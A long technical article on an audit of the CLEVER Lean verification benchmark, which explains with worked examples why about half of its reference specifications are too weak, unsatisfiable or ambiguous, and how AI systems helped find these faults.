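When Claude tried to prove its programs correct against the reference specifications of the 81 faulty entries, it blamed the specification in 42 cases and completed the proof in 34. In the other five, it ran out of time or blamed something else. So only trying to prove programs correct would have found about half of the faulty entries that comparing specifications found.

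One reason is that a correct program also satisfies a reference whose only flaw is being too weak. Another is that the agent saw the reference before writing its program, so it could match the reference even when the reference differed from the description.

Nine of the 16 entries in the GPT-5.1 control have faulty references. For five of them (50, 91, 116, 122 and 144), all three main systems reported a fault in the specification when they tried to prove a program correct. References 50 and 122 are unsatisfiable for some input, and the other three define the wrong result. None of the three systems reported a fault in the remaining four (20, 23, 24 and 105), which are too weak. For instance, the reference for entry 105 doesn't fix how often each element must occur, so it also accepts a program that drops duplicates.

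Comparing specifications can also miss errors, because an entry would count as OK if Claude made the same mistake as the author and nobody noticed. The researchers' manual review and the runs by GPT-5.4 and Kimi give some protection, but all three systems could share a misreading. The 65 matched references are therefore probably sound, although the audit did not establish this for each one, and more than 80 references could be faulty.

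### Checking a finding by hand

Each finding comes with an argument, usually a specific input on which the reference goes wrong, so readers don't have to take the agent's word for it. Entry 12 is a good example. The task is to return the longest string in a list, the first one in case of a tie, and `none` for an empty list. In the copy of the dataset that Thakur and colleagues publish, the reference has this form:

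```lean
(result = none ↔ strings.length = 0) ∨
(∃ longest, result = some longest ∧ longest ∈ strings ∧ ...)
```

A program that returns "hello" for every non-empty list meets the reference, although one of the entry's own tests expects "ccc" for the list ["a", "bb", "ccc"]. With that list, the result is not `none` and the list is not empty, so both sides of the ↔ in the first line are false. Two false statements are equivalent, so the first line is true. The ∨ means "or", so the whole condition holds regardless of the second line.

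The reference is indisputably wrong, but Sosso and colleagues' summary of the mistake, an "or" in place of an "and", is slightly off. Replacing the ∨ with "and" would make the reference unsatisfiable, because the second line requires the result to be in the list, which is impossible for an empty list. Replacing the ↔ with "and" fixes the mistake.

Lean can confirm that the reference accepts "hello", but a person or a model has to judge from the description and the tests that "hello" is a wrong answer. This judgement is easy for entry 12. It is unnecessary when no program can meet a reference, because such a reference is useless under any reading. Other cases are less clear, so Sosso and colleagues call the references "arguably" faulty.

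Entry 104 is one of these. The task is to keep only the numbers that have no even digit. The reference wrongly keeps zero because it represents zero as having no digits. But HumanEval's description specifies a list of positive integers, so the author could reasonably have ignored zero. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Kimi flagged this reference as faulty.

The paper is inconsistent about entry 27, where the task is to swap upper and lower case in a string. The reference requires each character of the output to have the opposite case but doesn't require it to be the same letter. Sosso and colleagues include the reference in their list of 80, but elsewhere they cite it as "an uncommon but defensible reading", which would make it a mismatch by their own definitions. The list seems right, since a program that turns every lower-case letter into "A" could pass.

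### How independent are the confirmations?

The verdicts on all 161 entries come from Claude's runs. Results from GPT-5.4 and Kimi could support a verdict or cast doubt on it, but they did not change the list. Because GPT-5.4 and Kimi are different models in different frameworks, 77 of the 81 findings are unlikely to be a quirk of Claude. But a bias in the instructions would affect all three systems, because they used the same definitions of ISSUE and MISMATCH and received a guided prompt containing advice drawn from Claude's first run.

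Each model also judged disputes between its own specifications and someone else's. In the simple run, Claude attributed the disagreement to the reference 67 times and to its own specification 9 times. This ratio alone is not suspicious, given how many references turned out to be faulty, but it makes outside review important.

Sosso and colleagues reviewed Claude's outputs and found every classification reliable and well argued. However, they read Claude's arguments before judging the entries themselves, and a persuasive argument can make one reading look like the only one. Their agreement with Claude is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between people who classified the entries independently.

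The strongest confirmation comes from Thakur and colleagues, who created CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues sent them the findings with the supporting arguments, and they accepted every one. They know best what each reference was supposed to express, and they had a reason to defend their work. They had claimed in their abstract that CLEVER avoids specifications that allow vacuous solutions, and findings such as the one on entry 12 directly contradict this. But they too were given finished arguments to assess. Their acceptance makes it unlikely that many of the 80 references are correct. It doesn't settle how many faults the audit missed, or where to draw the line between a fault and a mismatch.

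Several Lean specialists could fill this gap by each classifying a random sample of references, including some that the audit marked OK, without seeing the agents' arguments. Until then, it is safer to say that about half of CLEVER's references have a demonstrable fault than to give the exact count.

### Have the authors released a corrected CLEVER?

CLEVER's developers partially patched the benchmark after the December 2025 report. Sosso and colleagues ran the main audit on their own copy, correcting typos, formatting and faulty test cases as they went but leaving the references and helper functions unchanged. They say the audit's corrections will go into CLEVER's next release.

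That release had not appeared by mid-June 2026. The public dataset still contained the faulty reference for entry 12 on 26 May. When OpenTrain, a third-party site that tracks the code behind research papers, checked CLEVER's repository on 16 June, it listed the last change as 3 April. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the uncorrected dataset. There was still no sign of a corrected release in early October, although an unannounced update is possible.

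Anyone who downloaded CLEVER in the weeks after the audit first appeared got the faulty references. Sosso and colleagues have published all their findings with supporting arguments, so users can already leave out the 81 affected entries or report results on them separately.

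## What mistakes do the authors of reference specifications make?

Sosso and colleagues had Claude classify CLEVER's 80 faulty references by type of mistake. The 12 resulting types form two groups. In 48 references, the author apparently had the right idea but wrote Lean that means something else. In 34, the specification describes the wrong task, leaves out a requirement, or adds one. Two references (130 and 139) are in both groups.

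| Type of mistake | References | Entries discussed below |
|---|---|---|
| **Slips in writing Lean** | **48** | |
| "And" confused with "implies" | 15 | 24, 49, 72, 152 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | 23, 45, 75, 88 |
| "For every" covers the wrong cases | 7 | 7, 125 |
| Natural-number arithmetic | 4 | 153 |
| Out-of-range access to a list | 4 | 66 |
| Mixed number types | 3 | 100 |
| An alternative that is always true | 3 | 12, 161 |
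| An existence condition that is trivially met | 2 | 34, 39 |
| **Errors of meaning** | **34** | |
| Wrong formula, operation or relation | 21 | 47, 89, 94, 114 |
| Missing constraint | 8 | 105 |
| Missing edge case | 4 | 5 |
| Extra constraint | 2 | 71 |

The individual counts add up to 85 because five references have two types of mistake.

Lean writes "and" as ∧, "or" as ∨, "not" as ¬, "implies" as → and "if and only if" as ↔. P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Many of the mistakes result from this rule. The Lean lines below are from Thakur and colleagues' published dataset, unless labelled as reconstructions. Reconstructions follow the one-line summaries in the audit and may differ from the original wording.

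### "And" where the author meant "implies"

Entry 152 supplies two lists, the scores of some matches and someone's guesses, and asks how far off each guess was. The description says that the lists are equally long. Here is a reconstruction of the reference:

```lean
scores.length = guesses.length ∧ (conditions on the result)
```

For the scores [1, 2] and the guesses [1], the part before ∧ becomes 2 = 1, which is false. This makes the whole line false whatever the program returns, so the reference is unsatisfiable. If the line used → instead of ∧, the false condition would make it true, so the program could return anything for lists that the description rules out.

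The original line for entry 49, which asks for 2ⁿ modulo p, has the same fault:

```lean
0 < p ∧ result < p ∧ (∃ k : Nat, p * k + result = Nat.pow 2 n)
```

No output satisfies this for p = 0. Changing the first ∧ to → repairs it.

The same type also includes the opposite mistake, an implication where the author needed "and". Entry 24 asks for the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n:

```lean
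0 < n → 0 < result → result ∣ n → ∀ x, x ∣ n → x ≠ n → x ≤ result
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides". The reference should require the program to return a positive divisor, but the arrows turn this requirement into an assumption. If the result is 0 or doesn't divide n, the assumption fails and the line is true. For n = 15 the right answer is 5, but the reference also accepts 0, 7 and 1,000, and rejects only 1 and 3. If the second and third arrows were replaced with ∧, the reference would still accept 15 as the answer for 15.

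Entry 72, the palindrome problem, is also too weak. Write P for "the list is a palindrome" and W for "its sum is at most w". The reference then has four clauses:

```lean
(result → P) ∧ (result → W) ∧ (¬P → ¬result) ∧ (¬W → ¬result)
```

The last two clauses restate the first two, since "if the result is true, P holds" is equivalent to "if P fails, the result is false". None of the four requires the result to be true when both conditions hold, so a program that always returns false satisfies the reference specification, even though the right answer for the list [3] and the limit 5 is true.

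The original one-line version, `result ↔ P ∧ W`, was correct. Thakur and colleagues introduced the mistake when they split it up to stop models from copying it.

Judging by the audit's summaries, five of the 15 references in this group (24, 72, 84, 110 and 140) are too weak. The other ten appear to rule out every output, or every correct one, for at least one input.

### Missing parentheses

Just as multiplication comes before addition, Lean applies ∧ before ∨, then →, and ↔ last. Twelve references lack the parentheses needed to override this order. Entry 23 asks for the length of a string:

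```lean
result = 0 ↔ string.isEmpty ∧
(0 < result → result - 1 = implementation (string.drop 1))
```

The author evidently intended two separate requirements. The result should be 0 exactly when the string is empty, and a positive result should be one more than the program's result for the string without its first character. If A is "the result is 0", B is "the string is empty" and C is the condition in parentheses, the intended specification is (A ↔ B) ∧ C, but Lean parses the line as A ↔ (B ∧ C). The table compares the two specifications for a correct program and for one that always returns 1.

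| Input | Output | A | B | C | (A ↔ B) ∧ C | A ↔ (B ∧ C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "abc" | 3 (correct) | false | false | true | true | true |
| "abc" | 1 (wrong) | false | false | false | **false** | **true** |
| "" | 0 (correct) | true | true | true | true | true |
| "" | 1 (wrong) | false | true | false | **false** | **true** |

The intended version rejects the wrong program on both inputs, but the actual reference accepts it on both. The reference is too weak because it accepts any positive number for a non-empty string.

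Entry 45 asks for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. Its reference is even weaker:

```lean
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → (2 * result) / a = h)
```

Because ∧ binds more tightly than →, everything after the first arrow applies only when a = 0. The area formula is inside that part, so it never has any effect. For a base of 5 and a height of 3, the area is 7.5, but the reference accepts any number.

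In entry 88, the program must sort a list in ascending order if the sum of the first and last elements is odd, and in descending order if it is even. Here is a reconstruction of the clause:

```lean
odd → ascending ∧ even → descending
```

Lean parses this as odd → ((ascending ∧ even) → descending). If the sum of the first and last elements is even, "odd" is false, so the clause is true. If the sum is odd, "ascending ∧ even" is false, so the inner implication is true and the clause is too. The clause therefore never restricts the order. For [2, 3, 1], the sum is 2 + 1 = 3, so the right answer is [1, 2, 3], but the reference also accepts [3, 2, 1].

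Missing parentheses can also make a reference unsatisfiable. The task in entry 75 is to decide whether a number below 100 is the product of three primes, and the reference has the form `a < 100 → result ↔ (three such primes exist)`. Lean reads this as `(a < 100 → result) ↔ (three such primes exist)`. For a = 101, the left side is true whatever the result, because 101 is not below 100, and the right side is false because 101 is prime, so no output satisfies the reference.

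According to the audit's summaries, at least eight of the 12 references in this group are too weak (23, 45, 51, 69, 85, 88, 93 and 126). Sosso and colleagues did not classify missing parentheses or the confusion of "and" with "implies" as weakening, so the "other" group in the earlier comparison contains many references that are too weak. The real difference between how often Claude proved programs correct against weak references and against other faulty ones is therefore probably larger than it appeared in that comparison.

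### "For every" applied to the wrong cases

Entry 125 (problem 129 in HumanEval) concerns a square grid of numbers. The task is to find the path through k neighbouring cells whose list of numbers comes first in lexicographic order. If the rows are 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, the answer for k = 3 is [1, 2, 1].

The reference compares the result with paths of other lengths, not just those of length k. Suppose the comparison works like dictionary order, where a path comes after any shorter path that it begins with. Then [1] comes before [1, 2, 1], and every three-cell path comes after its own first cell. No three-cell path can be the smallest, so the reference is unsatisfiable. The author should have restricted the comparison to paths of length k.

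In entry 7, a similar mistake makes the reference too weak. The program must return the strings that contain a given substring. The reference puts this requirement inside a condition that begins "for every position i in the result". An empty result has no positions, so it always satisfies the condition. For the list ["abc"] and the substring "a", the right answer is ["abc"], but the reference also accepts the empty list.

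### Operations that return a value when they should fail

Lean functions must be defined for every input, so they often return an arbitrary but fixed value where Python would raise an error or return a negative number.

One mistake is to subtract natural numbers when the result can be negative. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so it defines 2 − 5 as 0. The program for entry 153 receives a class name and a list of extension names, and must pick the strongest extension. Strength is the number of upper-case letters minus the number of lower-case letters. The extensions "abc" and "de" have strengths −3 and −2, so for a class named C the right answer is "C.de". The reference specification computes both strengths as 0, so it accepts the wrong answer "C.abc" and is too weak. If it also enforces HumanEval's rule that the first extension wins a tie, it rejects "C.de" and is too strong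 as well.

Another mistake is accessing a list element that doesn't exist. The expression `string.data[0]!` means the first character of a string. If the string is empty, Lean uses the default character, "A", whose code is 65. Entry 66 asks for the sum of the codes of a string's upper-case letters. Its reference specification handles strings of length 1 separately. For all other strings, it recursively requires the result to equal the program's result for the rest of the string, plus the code of the first character if that is an upper-case letter.

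The empty string doesn't have length 1, so it falls under the recursive rule. Its first character defaults to "A", and the rest is still empty. If r is the result for the empty string, the reference requires r = 65 + r, which is impossible. The right answer is 0, which the entry's first test checks for. Entry 64, which counts vowels, is unsatisfiable for the same reason, since the default character is a vowel.

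Mixed number types cause three more faults. In entry 100, the reference requires the returned list of numbers to have length n. The length is a natural number, but the reference declares n as an integer, which may be negative. Lean converts the length to an integer without an error, and the requirement can't be met for n = −1 because no list has length −1. HumanEval's description specifies a positive n, but the reference omits this precondition.

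### Clauses that are always true

Entry 12, whose reference accepts "hello" as the longest string in any non-empty list, belongs to a group in which one alternative of an "or" is too easy to satisfy. Entry 161 is a simpler case. The program must swap the case of every letter in a string, or reverse the string if it contains no letters. Here is a reconstruction of the reference:

```lean
(has_letters → case_swapped) ∨ (¬has_letters → reversed)
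```

Every string either has letters or doesn't, so one of the two implications always has a false assumption and is therefore true. Because the reference joins the implications with ∨, one true implication makes the whole condition true. For "ab", the correct output is "AB", but the reference also accepts "ab". Replacing ∨ with ∧ would fix this.

Entry 34 asks for the distinct elements of a list in sorted order:

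```lean
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1) ∧ List.Sorted Int.le result
```

This specification should require the result to contain every element of the list l once, but it also accepts an empty result. No x belongs to an empty result, so the left side of ↔ is false for every x. No x occurs in it once either, so the right side is also false and the two sides agree. An empty list also counts as sorted. For [5, 3, 5], the right answer is [3, 5], but the reference also accepts [], [3] and [5].

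The audit lists entry 34 under trivially met existence conditions, although the line contains no "there exists". The line mistakenly places a requirement on the result inside the condition for belonging to the result. Entry 72 also fits its type loosely, since its actual fault is a missing clause. The counts for the 12 types are therefore approximate, and another reviewer would probably sort some entries differently.

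### Errors of meaning

A mistake in encoding the intended task usually makes a specification too weak or unsatisfiable. When the author specifies the wrong task, the specification typically requires a particular wrong answer. It is then too weak because it accepts that answer, and too strong because it rejects the correct one.

The program for entry 89 must encrypt a string by moving each letter four places along the alphabet. HumanEval's example turns "hi" into "lm". The reference reverses the direction and describes decryption, so it requires "de" and rejects "lm". HumanEval's description may have caused the confusion, because it says the letters shift "down".

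The task in entry 94 is to sum the digits of the largest prime in a list. An inequality in the reference specification is reversed, so it selects the smallest prime instead. For [3, 181], the right answer is 1 + 8 + 1 = 10, but the reference requires 3.

The task in entry 47 is to compute the median of a list. For a list of even length, the median is the average of the two middle values, which are the largest value in the lower half and the smallest in the upper half. The reference specification swaps "largest" and "smallest", so it requires the midrange, the average of the list's minimum and maximum. For [0, 1, 4, 6], the median is 2.5, but the reference requires 3. The mistake affects only lists of even length.

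Eight references lack a constraint and so accept wrong answers. Two of them (97 and 99) also reject right answers for some inputs. In entry 105, the program must pick out the numbers from 1 to 9 in a list, sort them in descending order and replace them with their English names. For [1, 1, 2] the right answer is ["Two", "One", "One"]. The reference doesn't check how often a name occurs, so it also accepts ["Two", "One"].

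Missing edge cases are a similar mistake but affect only a few inputs. The task in entry 5 is to insert a delimiter between every two neighbouring elements of a list. For the list [1] and the delimiter 4, the right answer is [1], because there is nothing to separate, but a clause in the reference specification accepts [1, 4].

The reference for entry 71 is one of only two with an extra constraint. The task is to compute the area of a triangle from its three sides, rounded to two decimal places. The reference requires the square of the result to be within 1/10,000 of the exact square of the area. For sides of 4, 8 and 5, the exact square is 66.9375. The rounded area is 8.18, whose square is 66.9124, about 0.025 away. The reference is too strong because it rejects this correctly rounded answer, which is also the answer in the entry's own test.

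The line between the two groups isn't sharp. Entry 114 asks for the smallest sum of any contiguous part of a list, but its reference uses Lean's `List.sublists`, which, despite its name, also returns selections that skip elements. For [−1, 5, −1] the right answer is −1, but the reference requires −2, the sum of the first and last elements. The audit classes this as an error of meaning, although the author probably understood the task and misunderstood the Lean library.

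String functions behave in similarly unexpected ways in entries 117 and 134. Entry 103 rounds down because of natural-number division, and entry 159 has a gap because of natural-number subtraction. The audit also places all of these in the second group. Moving them to the first would raise the share of faulty references with Lean-specific mistakes from 60% to about two thirds.

### Defects outside the reference

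Besides the reference, each CLEVER entry has parts that a model may not change, such as function signatures, helper definitions and the theorem to prove. Sosso and colleagues found that these parts make four entries infeasible. Entry 160 has the faulty helper function described earlier, and entry 32 lacks a precondition. The other two, 39 and 123, depend on unsolved problems in mathematics.

Entry 39 asks for the n-th prime Fibonacci number. The first few are 2, 3, 5, 13 and 89, but nobody has proved the conjecture that there are infinitely many. The correctness theorem covers every n. If there were only 50 prime Fibonacci numbers, for example, no program could return a valid result for n = 51. Proving any program correct would therefore prove the conjecture. Thakur and colleagues knew this and kept the entry, with a note in its description that a proof requires the conjecture. They also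 discuss the problem in their paper and suggest limiting the number of computation steps as one way around such obstacles.

The reference for entry 39 has a separate mistake, which is why it is also among the 80. It requires the result to be a prime Fibonacci number for which exactly one set of n − 1 smaller prime Fibonacci numbers exists. For n > 1, exactly one such set exists only if there are exactly n − 1 smaller prime Fibonacci numbers, so the reference is correct. For n = 1, the set has to be empty, and there is exactly one empty set however many smaller prime Fibonacci numbers there are. The reference therefore accepts any prime Fibonacci number, such as 13, when the right answer is 2.

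Because of these two defects, a model that wrote a correct specification of the task could neither prove nor disprove CLEVER's equivalence theorem without resolving whether there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. If there are infinitely many, some program returns 13 for n = 1 and the right answer for every other n. This program meets the reference but not the correct specification, so the two specifications are not equivalent. If there are only finitely many, no program meets either specification, so they are vacuously equivalent.

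The task in entry 123 is to list the odd numbers in the Collatz sequence that starts from a positive integer n. In this sequence, each even number x is followed by x/2 and each odd number x by 3x + 1. For n = 5 the sequence is 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so the answer is [1, 5]. According to the unproven Collatz conjecture, every such sequence reaches 1. If some sequence grew forever, it would contain infinitely many odd numbers, and no finite list could hold them. Sosso and colleagues conclude that a correctness proof would essentially require proving the conjecture.

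Entries 39 and 160 were already among the 81 faulty entries, but 32 and 123 were not. So 83 of the 161 entries have a faulty reference or a fixed part that makes the programming task infeasible. The other 78 have no known defect of either kind.

### How Claude's own mistakes differ

Claude also wrote faulty specifications during the audit, and Sosso and colleagues had it classify them in the same way. They report only two encoding slips across all of its runs: an existence condition that was trivially met and a mixed number type. Claude didn't confuse "and" with "implies" or leave out necessary parentheses in any specification that it recognized as faulty.

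Claude's most common mistake was to leave out a constraint. Under the simple prompt, it found its own specification at fault in 10 cases. Five had a missing constraint, two had the wrong meaning and two had an extra constraint. Under the guided prompt, which included advice on when to impose constraints, it found only two faults, both errors of meaning. When Claude had to produce several readings of each description, missing constraints were again the most common mistake. Of the 290 candidates, 23 had a missing constraint, 13 had the wrong meaning and 3 had an extra constraint, with a few candidates counted twice. Sosso and colleagues attribute these mistakes partly to the larger number of specifications and partly to the prompt, which encouraged Claude to explore unusual readings.

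By comparison, a missing constraint appears in only 8 of CLEVER's 80 faulty references, while 48 have an encoding slip.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Claude found and classified the faults in its own specifications, and it may have overlooked misreadings that seemed natural to it. Claude also had more freedom under the simple prompt, whereas CLEVER's specifications had to avoid any wording that a model could copy as a program. But the guided prompt asked Claude for a similar style, and Claude's specifications had fewer faults under that prompt, so style alone doesn't explain the difference.

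If models write more of the references in future benchmarks, faults may become harder to notice. An encoding error that makes a reference unsatisfiable blocks every correctness proof, so the author has a reason to recheck it, but a missing constraint usually doesn't stop anyone from proving a correct program correct. When Claude later tried to prove programs correct against its own specifications, the attempts exposed only a handful of further faults in them.

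### Why type-checking and review missed these mistakes

Lean's type checker accepted all 80 faulty references. It checks that a specification is a well-formed proposition, so it doesn't catch P ∧ Q and P → Q being confused, since both are well formed. It also gives no warning when an expression subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one or looks up the first character of an empty string, because Lean defines a value for both. A Python programmer would expect an error in the second case and might not notice the mistake in Lean.

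Human reviewers read each reference too, but the layout of a specification can mislead them. In entry 23, the two intended requirements are on separate lines, and the second is in parentheses, so the text looks correctly grouped. Many of the other mistakes show up only on inputs that the description excludes or doesn't mention, such as p = 0, lists of unequal length or the empty string, so a reviewer who checks entry 49 or entry 152 against a typical example will find nothing wrong.

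CLEVER's measures against copying make its reference specifications harder to review and have introduced errors into at least some of them. For entry 23, `result = string.length` would be a correct specification that anyone could check at a glance, but it would give away the program. CLEVER uses a recursive condition instead, which contains a mistake. Splitting up the specification for entry 72 also introduced a mistake.

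Correctness proofs expose some types of mistake much better than others. When Claude tried to prove its programs correct against the references, it blamed the reference in 10 of the 15 entries that confuse "and" with "implies" and in 15 of the 21 with the wrong meaning. It did so in only 3 of the 12 with missing parentheses and 2 of the 8 with a missing constraint, as expected if most of these references are too weak, because a correct program also satisfies a weak reference. For the same reason, CLEVER's complete proof for entry 72 could not reveal the missing clause.

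The example tests did not help much either. Lean runs them on programs, and most entries have no reference program. In the dataset that Thakur and colleagues publish, the tests for such entries are often commented out, so mistakes in the tests could also go unnoticed. The task in entry 51 is to remove the vowels from a string, but its Lean tests belong to entry 10, where the task is to make a palindrome, so the expected output for "cat" is "catac". The reference for entry 51 accepts the empty string for any input, and a correct test on "abcdef" would at least catch a program that exploits this. Entry 47 has a test that gives the median of [−10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] as 15, a mistake inherited from HumanEval. The correct median is 8, and the faulty reference describes the midrange, which is 495, so even a reviewer who compared the reference with this test could not have told which of them to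 correct.

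## When is a reference ambiguous rather than wrong?

CLEVER can reject a correct specification even when the reference contains no mistake. This happens when the description leaves a question open and the model's specification resolves it differently from the reference. Sosso and colleagues found 13 such mismatches, and the benchmark's authors accepted all 13 classifications. A mismatch lowers a model's score as much as an error in the reference does, but it comes from a gap in the description.

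### What counts as a contradiction?

The audit's test for an error is whether a specification contradicts the description or the test cases. In a mismatch, neither specification does.

Each test case consists of an input and one expected output. A specification that rejects the expected output is clearly wrong. If it accepts that output along with others, the test alone can't show whether the specification is wrong, because a problem can have several right answers. We can call the specification wrong only if the problem description rules out the other outputs.

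Classifying entry 20 requires both the description and the test. The task is to return the two numbers in a list that are closest to each other. The description doesn't specify whether two equal numbers count as a pair, but they must, because the expected output for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2] is (2, 2). According to the audit's summary, the reference checks only for the smallest gap between different values, so it also accepts (1, 2). That is defensible from the description alone, but it is an error given the test, because the two 2s are closer.

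It also matters how much an unspecified case affects other cases. The reference for entry 0 allows any answer for very short lists, which the audit calls a mismatch. The reference for entry 78 allows any answer for the empty string, which the audit calls an error, probably because the empty string is the base case of a recursive rule and a wrong value there can carry over to longer strings.

### The 13 mismatches by type

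Claude sorted the mismatches by the choice that separates the two readings. Entries that involve more than one choice appear in several rows of the table. The last column covers all 142 differences that Claude classified in its three specification runs, including those on entries whose final verdict was different.

| What the readings disagree about | Mismatch entries | Classified differences |
|---|---|---|
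| A broad class of inputs, such as malformed strings | 1, 6, 17, 19, 120, 157 | 49 |
| A few edge cases, such as the empty list | 0, 21, 57 | 24 |
| Order or repetition in the output | 19, 29, 30, 87 | 26 |
| Canonical form, such as leading zeros | None | 11 |
| How to split or filter the data | 1, 6, 17, 19 | 17 |
| The behaviour of Lean's types | None | 5 |
| The formulation of the task | 32, 57 | 10 |

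The first two rows concern the boundary of the input domain. They account for 73 of the 142 differences and nine of the 13 entries.

In entry 21, the program must rescale a list of at least two numbers so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. No program can do this for [3, 3, 3], because the same number is both the smallest and the largest. A specification could reasonably exclude such lists, allow any output for them, or require a particular output such as zeros. No two of these choices are equivalent, so reasonable specifications can disagree.

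Entry 17 asks for the lengths of musical notes in a string, where "o" stands for a whole note of four beats. In Thakur and colleagues' dataset, the reference splits the string at every space and assigns zero beats to any piece that isn't a known note. Two spaces between two whole notes produce an empty piece, so the reference requires [4, 0, 4], while a specification that skips empty pieces requires [4, 4]. The description doesn't mention double spaces. The reference for entry 117 also keeps empty pieces, but this makes it unsatisfiable, and the audit classifies that as an error.

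The share of differences at the edge of the input domain depended on the prompt. It was 8 of 24 under the simple prompt, 22 of 34 under the guided prompt and 43 of 84 when Claude had to list several readings. The guided prompt included advice on edge cases, and the third included an instruction to vary the preconditions. The total of 73 therefore partly reflects what the researchers asked for.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) compared specifications from the LeetProof system with VERINA's reference specifications for 188 problems. In 14 cases, the two differed in a defensible choice of precondition. Only three differences came from wording that allowed several interpretations of the task.

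### Entry 32: an exact root or an approximate one?

The task in entry 32 is to find a root of a polynomial, a number x at which the polynomial equals zero. The input lists the coefficients, starting with the constant term, so [1, 2] stands for 1 + 2x, whose root is −0.5. The description allows only lists with an even number of coefficients and a non-zero leading coefficient, because this "guarantees a solution".

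Over the real numbers, a polynomial with an even number of coefficients always has a zero, because its degree is odd. It is negative far out in one direction and positive far out in the other, so it must cross zero somewhere in between.

But CLEVER's function signature requires the program to return a rational number. Lean's real numbers are not a computable type, and a developer acknowledges the problem in a comment in the entry. Some odd-degree polynomials, such as x³ + 2 (represented in the input as [2, 0, 0, 1]), have no rational root. Suppose a fraction p/q in lowest terms were a root. Then p³ = −2q³, so p is even and we can write p = 2r. Substituting this gives 4r³ = −q³, so q is even too, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms.

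A literal specification of the task requires an exact root for every permitted list. No program that returns rational numbers can return one for x³ + 2, so the literal specification is unsatisfiable. The reference instead requires only an approximate root, with a tolerance of one millionth. For example, it accepts −1.259921, where x³ + 2 is about 0.0000002.

Neither the description nor the examples mention approximation. Every specification that the AI systems wrote for this entry required an exact root, so none matched the reference. A model that noticed the problem with the return type would still have had to guess the exact tolerance, because a specification with a tolerance of one thousandth is not equivalent to one with a tolerance of one millionth. Requiring an exact root only where a rational one exists would also have failed. For 1 + 2x, that specification accepts only −0.5, while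 the reference also accepts −0.5000001.

It is hard to say whether the reference or the generated specification is at fault in entry 32. The description requires x to be a root of the polynomial, but the reference accepts numbers that are not roots. However, a specification that requires an exact root cannot be satisfied when no rational root exists. Some of the systems' runs reported a mismatch, and others found the generated specification at fault. The final audit lists the entry as a mismatch and separately records a defect in its fixed parts, which lack the precondition that a rational root exists.

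Because of that defect, Sosso and colleagues count the programming task as infeasible. This seems right only under the exact reading. Bisection finds an approximate root by repeatedly halving an interval at whose ends the polynomial has opposite signs. Some program therefore meets the reference, although none of the three systems proved one correct. The program that came with CLEVER used the Newton–Raphson method, which can alternate between 0 and 1 forever on x³ − 2x + 2. In the preliminary study, Claude Code replaced that method with bisection.

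One of the tests uses a polynomial with the roots 1, 2 and 3 and accepts only exactly 1, although the description allows any root. It therefore rejects a program that returns 2, which satisfies both readings, and one that returns 1.0000001, which satisfies the reference.

### Must a filtered list keep its order?

Entry 30 has a one-line description: "Return only positive numbers in the list." Slightly condensed, its reference reads:

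```lean
result.all (fun x => x > 0 ∧ x ∈ numbers) ∧
numbers.all (fun x => x > 0 → x ∈ result) ∧
result.all (fun x => result.count x = numbers.count x)
```

The first line requires the result to contain only positive numbers from the input, the second requires it to contain all of them, and the third requires each to occur as often as it does in the input. None of the lines fixes their order. For [−1, 2, −4, 5, 6], the expected output is [2, 5, 6], but the reference accepts the three numbers in any of their six possible orders. Claude's specifications required the original order, so they were stronger than the reference and CLEVER rejected them.

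The task in entry 29 is to find the strings in a list that start with a given prefix, and the same disagreement arises. The description uses the word "filter", which most programmers take to imply that the remaining elements stay in order. The examples in both entries also keep the order.

The best argument for the references comes from entry 26, where the program must remove every number that occurs more than once. The description says that the remaining elements must keep their order. If HumanEval states this requirement whenever it applies, a reader may conclude that the order is free in descriptions that omit it. The argument isn't very strong, since several people may have written the descriptions without a common style.

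Entry 124 is ambiguous in a different way. It requires dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't say whether a month or day may have a single digit. The date 4-7-2026 is invalid if "mm" means exactly two digits, but valid if it only marks the position of the month. Questions of canonical form like this one account for 11 of the classified differences but none of the 13 mismatches.

Sosso and colleagues use entry 124 to illustrate ambiguity, but they list it as neither a mismatch nor an error. This can happen because an entry counts as OK if Claude's reading matches the author's, even when the description is ambiguous. CLEVER therefore probably contains well over 13 ambiguous descriptions.

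### Where auditors disagree

Auditors have disagreed with each other, and sometimes contradicted themselves, about whether a reference is wrong or ambiguous. For example, Sosso and colleagues list the reference for the case-swapping task in entry 27 as an error but also call it defensible. The defence would be that the description only asks for lower-case characters to become upper-case and vice versa, not for the letters to stay the same, so "Hello" could become "qZZZZ". But the entry's example gives "hELLO", and it's hard to imagine a user being happy with anything else.

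Their two lists of types also overlap. Confusing the median with the midrange is an example of a wrong meaning in the list of errors and of a "mathematically defensible" variant in the list of mismatches. The required result in entry 47 is the median, so the midrange is wrong.

Claude often gave the same entry different verdicts in different runs. Under the simple prompt, 10 of its 22 mismatch verdicts were on entries that the final audit lists as faulty, as were 11 of 31 under the guided prompt. All of these entries are on the list because the audit counts an entry as an error if any run gave that verdict, whatever the other runs found. Test cases justify this for entries like 20, but others may be listed only because Claude judged them more strictly in one run.

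Three of the five mismatches that GPT-5.4 called errors concern order or repetition (entries 29, 30 and 87). The question in entry 87 is whether a list of coordinates may contain the same coordinate twice.

Feng and colleagues' table of defects also lists entries 29 and 30, along with 27, among 16 CLEVER references with postconditions that are too weak. They used property-based testing to search for a second output that the reference accepts for a test input. This method assumes that each input has only one intended output, so a reordered list is enough for the references for entries 29 and 30 to count as faulty, whether or not the description requires an order.

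Feng and colleagues applied a different standard to specifications from their own system. They classed two of these as over-restrictive for including requirements that the problem didn't state, such as a rule for breaking ties. By that standard, a specification that requires the original order in entry 30 might be over-restrictive too.

CLEVER's authors have not settled the question either. Feng and colleagues report that CLEVER's authors acknowledged all of the CLEVER findings, which list entries 29 and 30 as defects. But CLEVER's authors also accepted Sosso and colleagues' verdict that both references are defensible readings. Perhaps they meant only that the references could be better, which is compatible with both findings. Their acceptance is much better evidence that a reference has a problem than that the problem is an error or a mismatch.

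### Can a model list every reading?

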